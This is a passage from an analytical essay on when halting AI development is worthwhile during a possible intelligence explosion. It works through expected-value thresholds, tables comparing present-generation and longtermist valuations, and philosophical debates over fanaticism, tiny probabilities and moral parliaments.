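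According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four possible futures and preferred one they call "Off Switch and Halt", which seems to depend on the fewest conditions. That counts in favour of a shutdown if the conditions are about equally likely, but a single condition, such as a ban that lasts for decades, could be less likely than several easier ones together.

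The most pessimistic people in the discussion also support stopping, but they don't necessarily think it would remove much risk. One gives a 98% chance that continued work at the major AI companies ends in extinction or the loss of any real human control. The same person puts the chance of extinction within three years at 95% if someone found a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence, even if only Washington and Beijing had it. They hope a delay would give someone time to find a miracle, though they can't guess what it would be. Even when q is very high, a halt is valuable only if a is not tiny, and here a depends almost entirely on that hope.

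### Removing a risk or postponing it

A halt removes risk if development never resumes or if catastrophe is less likely once it does, but only postpones risk if the same danger returns later. Some of Plan A's risk reduction would last because it comes from solving alignment before going further. A one-year ban after which companies carried on as before would mostly delay the risk.

Postponement still has some value for people alive today. In the running example, an unhalted explosion has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so delaying it by a year gives each person an extra tenth of a year of life on average. In Jones's model a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption, so the delay is worth about 0.45 years of output and the action threshold is about 1 in 45. Halving the risk is worth 6 years of output, with a threshold of 1 in 600. A ten-year postponement is worth about 4.5 years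 of output, or about three-quarters as much as halving the risk.

For longtermists, postponing the risk by a decade is worth almost nothing compared with halving it, so they should judge any halt by how much lower the risk would be when it ended.

People who expect superintelligence to prevent nearly all deaths have another reason to dislike a halt that only postpones the catastrophe. For them, the deaths during a one-year delay are equivalent to losing roughly 0.8 years of output. That is more than the 0.45 years gained, so such a halt would leave them worse off even if it had no other downside.

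A halt with a fixed end date is more likely to only postpone the risk than one that ends when a condition is met. Plan A lets the pause continue until researchers solve alignment, so its gains are more likely to last, but the agreement also has more time to break down. Alexander adds that the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulates while AI risk falls, and therefore thinks the delay should last decades, not centuries.

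Toby Ord's estimates imply that dangers other than AI add a little under 0.08 percentage points of existential risk a year, and superintelligence might end those dangers if it went well. By Kokotajlo's figures, a ten-year slowdown would remove about 3.5 points of AI risk a year, more than 40 times as much. But a century-long shutdown that lowered AI risk by only 5 points would remove 0.05 points a year, less than the other dangers would add.

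## The same halt priced under each valuation

The action threshold for each valuation is C / (a × q × D), where C is still 0.01 years of world output and D is the damage a halt averts. The product a × q is how far a halt cuts the chance of catastrophe if an explosion is under way. In the running example it is 0.05, because a 10% risk falls by half. A value of 0.5 is somewhat below the 68-percentage-point gap between Greenblatt's worst and best plans. A value of 0.005 would suit someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects a halt to halve it.

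For the first four rows of the table, D is the share of people who die times 120 years of output, Jones's value for the present generation. Future lives use the same conversion as the 10¹⁶ lives earlier, with a century per life and 4.5 years of consumption per year of life. A trillion lives are worth 10¹² × 100 × 4.5 / 8.2 billion, or about 55,000 years of today's output.

| What a catastrophe destroys | D in years of output | Threshold, a × q = 0.5 | a × q = 0.05 | a × q = 0.005 |
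|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of people, as in Covid-19 | 0.36 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 1.8 | never worthwhile |
| 10% of people | 12 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 6 |
| Half of people | 60 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 |
| Everyone alive | 120 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 60 |
| A trillion future lives | 55,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 550 million | 1 in 28 billion | 1 in 2.8 billion | 1 in 280 million |

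For example, the middle entry in the 10% row is 0.01 / (0.05 × 12), or 1 in 60. The trillion-life row is sensitive to the price of a life. At $1 million per life, D would be about 8,000 years and the middle threshold about 1 in 42,000.

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of an explosion should halt in every row of the middle column except the first. Counting future people doesn't change that decision, because the present generation alone justifies a halt at this price, but it does raise the most they should be willing to pay. With a × q at 0.05, the highest acceptable cost is 0.3 years of output if only the present generation counts, 137 years if a trillion future lives are at stake, and 1.4 million years for 10¹⁶. Even 137 years of output exceeds the 120 years at which Jones values the lives of everyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley object to this overshoot, which appears here without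 any tiny probabilities.

### Which choices move the threshold most

The next table starts from the running example's figure of 1 in 600 and changes one choice at a time, across roughly the range that the published cases cover.

| Choice | Range | Threshold | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people counted | none to 10¹⁶ | 1 in 600 to 1 in 2.8 billion | 4.6 million-fold |
| Share of people who die | 0.3% to everyone | 1 in 1.8 to 1 in 600 | 330-fold |
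| Deaths from delaying better medicine by a year, even on a false alarm | none to 0.7% of people | 1 in 600 to 1 in 7 | 85-fold |
| Price of a life | asteroid spending to the American price for everyone | 1 in 60 to 1 in 4,900 | 80-fold |
| Chance that an unhalted explosion ends in catastrophe (q) | 1% to 75% | 1 in 60 to 1 in 4,500 | 75-fold |
| Share of the risk that a halt removes (a) | 5% to 91% | 1 in 60 to 1 in 1,100 | 18-fold |

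The third, fourth and fifth rows are so close that slightly different ranges would reorder them. The last row is the least reliable, because *a* could also be zero or negative, in which case no probability of an explosion would justify a halt. Doubts about whether a halt would work can therefore matter more than the 18-fold change suggests.

Counting future people affects the threshold far more than the price of a life does only if there are a great many of them. Adding one future generation lowers the threshold by a factor of three, and counting the whole future at a 1% annual discount rate lowers it by a factor of about four. Under Thorstad's assumption that extinction risk stays at 20% per century, the factor is 19. The price of a life has a larger effect than any of these.

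The order also depends on the starting point. For someone who already counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the share of people who die hardly matters, but whether the loss is permanent matters a great deal. If 10% of people die and the survivors take a century to recover, the loss is 12 years of output for the dead and at most 55 years for the lost century, so the threshold is about 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 2.8 billion. A 1% chance that the survivors never recover lowers it to about 1 in 28 million.

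### Figures that don't fit the scale

Bostrom's 97% can't go in the first table because it is a value of q, and the table gives values of p. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives it as the highest chance of universal death at which launching superintelligence still lengthens people's expected lives. Anyone who mistook it for an action threshold would conclude that nobody should halt until they were almost certain of an explosion. Jones's cutoffs for adopting AI, such as 4.9% when AI only raises growth, are also limits on q.

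Turning Bostrom's figure into a threshold means putting back B, the benefit that a halt gives up. A halt is then worthwhile when p is above

C / (a × q × D − (1 − q) × B)

With his 3% discount rate, a life without superintelligence is worth 18.2 discounted years and a life after a successful launch 32.6, so B is 14.4 years. If 18.2 discounted years are worth Jones's 120 years of output, each is worth 6.6 years of output. For a permanent halt that always works, the denominator is 34 years of output at q = 60%, which gives a threshold of 1 in 3,400. The threshold is 1 in 1,250 at q = 50% and 1 in 180 at 45%. At 44% the denominator is just below zero, so there is no threshold.

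Over this range, a disagreement of a few points about q matters more than almost anything in the ranking table. The calculation also favors the halt, because it assumes that a permanent halt after a false alarm loses only 1% of a year's output and never delays any medicine. The case for a one-year halt is much less sensitive to these inputs, because such a halt only delays the benefit.

### Averaging the losses or the thresholds

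Most people who think about this will be unsure which row of the table is right. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a loss of 120 years of output and a loss of 120 million years. To keep the numbers simple, assume that every unhalted explosion ends in catastrophe and every halt prevents it, so a and q are both 1.

- Averaging the losses gives about 60 million years, and a threshold of 0.01 / 60 million, or nearly 2 in 10 billion.
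- The separate thresholds are 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 12 billion, and their average is about 1 in 24,000.

The two answers differ by a factor of 250,000. Expected loss gives the first, because it weights each possible loss by its probability, and the larger loss is so large that its weight hardly matters. If c is the credence in the larger loss, the expected loss is

(1 − c) × 120 + c × 120 million

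At c = 1%, the total is 1.2 million years. At c = one in a million, it is 240 years, and half of that comes from the larger figure. The smaller figure supplies most of the total only if a person is more than 99.9999% sure that the larger one is wrong.

Averaging the thresholds has the opposite fault, because the result depends mostly on the smallest loss. If someone has a 1% credence in a valuation on which the catastrophe does no harm, the threshold under that valuation is infinite, and so is their average. This case isn't contrived, because a bloodless takeover that leaves people comfortable does no harm if only deaths count.

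Averaging the thresholds also follows from expected value, but on a different scale. The first calculation assumes that a year of present output is worth the same under both valuations, which makes extinction a million times worse under the longtermist one. If extinction is instead equally bad under both, the longtermist valuation makes present output a million times less important. The loss from the halt is then a hundred-millionth under the longtermist valuation and 0.01 under the other, for an average of about 0.005. Dividing by 120 gives 1 in 24,000 again.

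The right scale depends on what the person is unsure about. If they are sure that future people count but don't know how long humanity will last, a year of output is worth the same however long that is, and they should average the losses. If they are unsure whether future people count, they need an exchange rate between two moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on how to set one.

### Accepting the largest figure

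*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends the view that for any guaranteed amount of moral value, a tiny chance of some enormous amount is better. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument gives the example of a charity whose project is probably physically impossible, but would do so much good if it worked that its expected value is very high. A fanatic would fund it ahead of a charity that offers a modest good. Halting at odds of 1 in 2.8 billion is a choice of the same kind.

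Wilkinson defends fanaticism mainly by pointing to what people must accept if they reject it. They must turn down attractive trade-offs, and they must either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. He thinks fanaticism is highly plausible by comparison.

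Beckstead and Thomas (2023) reach a less comfortable position in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their opening story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the chance by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of surviving, and dies that night.

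Although each swap looks sensible, making all of them looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must therefore have one of three unpleasant features.

- A *reckless* theory favours giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain.
- A *timid* theory sometimes favours refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C, without A being better than C.

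A similar series of steps leads down the table of thresholds. Someone who would halt at 1 in 600 to protect the present generation would presumably halt at slightly longer odds to protect ten times as many people. If we repeat that step, we eventually reach odds at which hardly anyone would halt.

Reckless theories have problems too. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so by that measure it is better than any prize it can give. A person with two such gambles who learned the result of one would always want to swap that result for the other gamble, even though neither was better beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that a version of this problem affects reckless theories in general, even those that reject expected value.

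Reckless people are also likely to care only about infinite payoffs, because if a long enough finite future is worth any risk, an endless one must be too. The 10¹⁶ lives in the table would then be irrelevant, and a halt would matter only if it changed the chance of an infinitely good future. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that seeking infinite value may largely coincide in practice with seeking large finite value, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes is better placed to find infinite value if any exists. That would favour a halt that made superintelligence safer and count against one that permanently prevented it.

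It is still an open question whether any of these drawbacks is worse than timidity. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are not all compatible with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) asks whether to make significant sacrifices to slightly lower the chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is the version of the question closest to a halt. He examines two of the arguments for doing so, one from Wilkinson and one from Beckstead and Thomas.

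### Capping the loss or ignoring small chances

People who won't act on the largest figure can cap the value they assign to the future. If no future were worth more than 55,000 years of today's output, the threshold in the running example could not fall below 1 in 280,000. But the cap then determines the threshold, and nobody has a good way to choose the cap.

A cap also makes the value of saving people depend on what happens elsewhere. If the universe already contains many wonderful lives in distant galaxies, its value may be close to the limit, and saving everyone on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a utopia whose historians can't rule out a hidden, horrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and a modest benefit for everyone alive would hardly matter. It could be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the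 past was horrible. A cap can therefore lead people to bet on remote possibilities, which it was meant to prevent.

Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because further years of miserable life don't seem to become less bad. A cap on the value of good lives would limit the loss from extinction, but not the loss from a catastrophe in which AIs created enormous numbers of suffering minds.

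The other option is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714. A *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's work on tiny probabilities mentions that this protects people from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomical reward. But whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. An AI catastrophe could come from a virus, a war or a poisoned atmosphere, in any month of any year, and each detailed version might be improbable enough to ignore even if the total probability of catastrophe was not.

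Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ignoring the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. The probability cutoff for what to ignore still causes trouble. Suppose it is 1 in 100,000, a figure they use as an illustration. If q is 10%, the chance of catastrophe reaches the cutoff when the chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000. Below that, even the loss of 10¹⁶ lives would not justify a halt that required any real sacrifice. Not far above it, the same loss could justify giving up thousands of years of output.

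A person who puts the chance of an explosion at 5% faces a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. That is far above any cutoff for ignoring tiny probabilities, so the 10¹⁶ figure still implies vast sacrifices for them. Only a lower D or some limit on sacrifice would change that.

Doubt about moral theories brings the problem back even for people who favour a cap. Suppose someone handles moral uncertainty with expected utility, and prefers one option to another whenever every theory they take seriously ranks it at least as high and one ranks it higher. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, their overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories:

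u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, with every weight α above zero

If any one of these utilities has no upper limit, neither does the sum. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that even the slightest credence in a reckless theory then makes the person reckless. This argument doesn't require an exchange rate between the theories. A smaller weight on the reckless theory raises the required payoff, but some finite payoff is always enough.

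### Giving each view a share of influence

One option, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman call My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely and ignore the rest. The largest loss then matters only to someone who finds the theory behind it most likely. But a small change in credence can have a huge effect. With losses of 120 years and 120 million years, lowering credence in the smaller one from 51% to 49% would change the threshold from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 12 billion.

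A moral parliament avoids that jump. In Bostrom's (2009) version, each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates decide what to do. He called the idea a kind of metaphor and admitted that it leaves some details open. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, fill in some of these with proportional chances voting, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use bargaining theory to model the delegates' negotiations.

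Suppose half the delegates count only people alive now, half count 10¹⁶ future lives, and a × q is 0.05. If everyone votes once without bargaining, all the delegates vote for a halt when the chance of an explosion is above 1 in 600. Between 1 in 600 and 1 in 2.8 billion, only the longtermists do, so a halt has a 50% chance of winning. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives makes the longtermists favor a halt more strongly but gives them no more votes. Evidence that raises the chance of an explosion past 1 in 600 therefore still changes the outcome.

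Repeated votes weaken this protection. If developers set off a weak alarm every few months and each vote to halt has an even chance of passing, the chance of at least one halt after five alarms is 97%. Bargaining might work better. Delegates for the present generation could accept a halt on weak evidence if it were short and did little harm, and if governments used the time to get existing medical AI to more patients. The longtermists would have good reason to agree, because they care much more about the risk than about the harm from a halt.

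The parliament would also need delegates who expect superintelligence to lengthen people's lives. A discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes their view as a possible "caucus in a 'moral parliament'". They and the longtermists could easily reject a permanent halt and approve a short one.

### When almost any evidence is enough

Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 2.8 billion, and no study could distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. At the longtermist threshold, an anonymous rumour that a laboratory's models had begun to improve themselves would be enough to justify a halt. The ordinary AI progress of ten years ago would also have justified one, since few people could have been sure enough that AI was not running away.

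Someone who followed this rule would therefore halt at once and stay halted, because no realistic evidence could push the probability back below the threshold. Better monitoring of AI research would not help them decide whether to halt, but it might help them choose when to halt and for how long, since those choices affect how much risk a halt removes. At the threshold, there would be about 2.8 billion false alarms for each real explosion. At 1% of a year's output each, they would cost 28 million years of output, the amount the rule allows for cutting the risk to 10¹⁶ lives by five percentage points.

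The rule gives such extreme results partly because it measures the loss in future lives but the cost of a halt only in present output. A longtermist should also count the halt's effect on the future. If a halt delays superintelligence by a year, even on a false alarm, it could lose about 0.08% of the whole future, because the other dangers in Ord's estimates would last a year longer. If an explosion is under way, a halt saves 5% of the future, so the threshold is 0.0008 / 0.05, or about 1 in 60, and the number of future lives cancels out.

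The 1 in 60 threshold is roughly 46 million times higher than 1 in 2.8 billion, and well within the range that evidence could affect. It is also ten times higher than the 1 in 600 for someone who counts only the present generation and ignores delayed medicine. The 1 in 60 is an upper estimate, because superintelligence might end only some of the other dangers, or companies might make up for lost time after a false alarm. If the halt caused only a tenth of the assumed loss, the threshold would be about 1 in 600.
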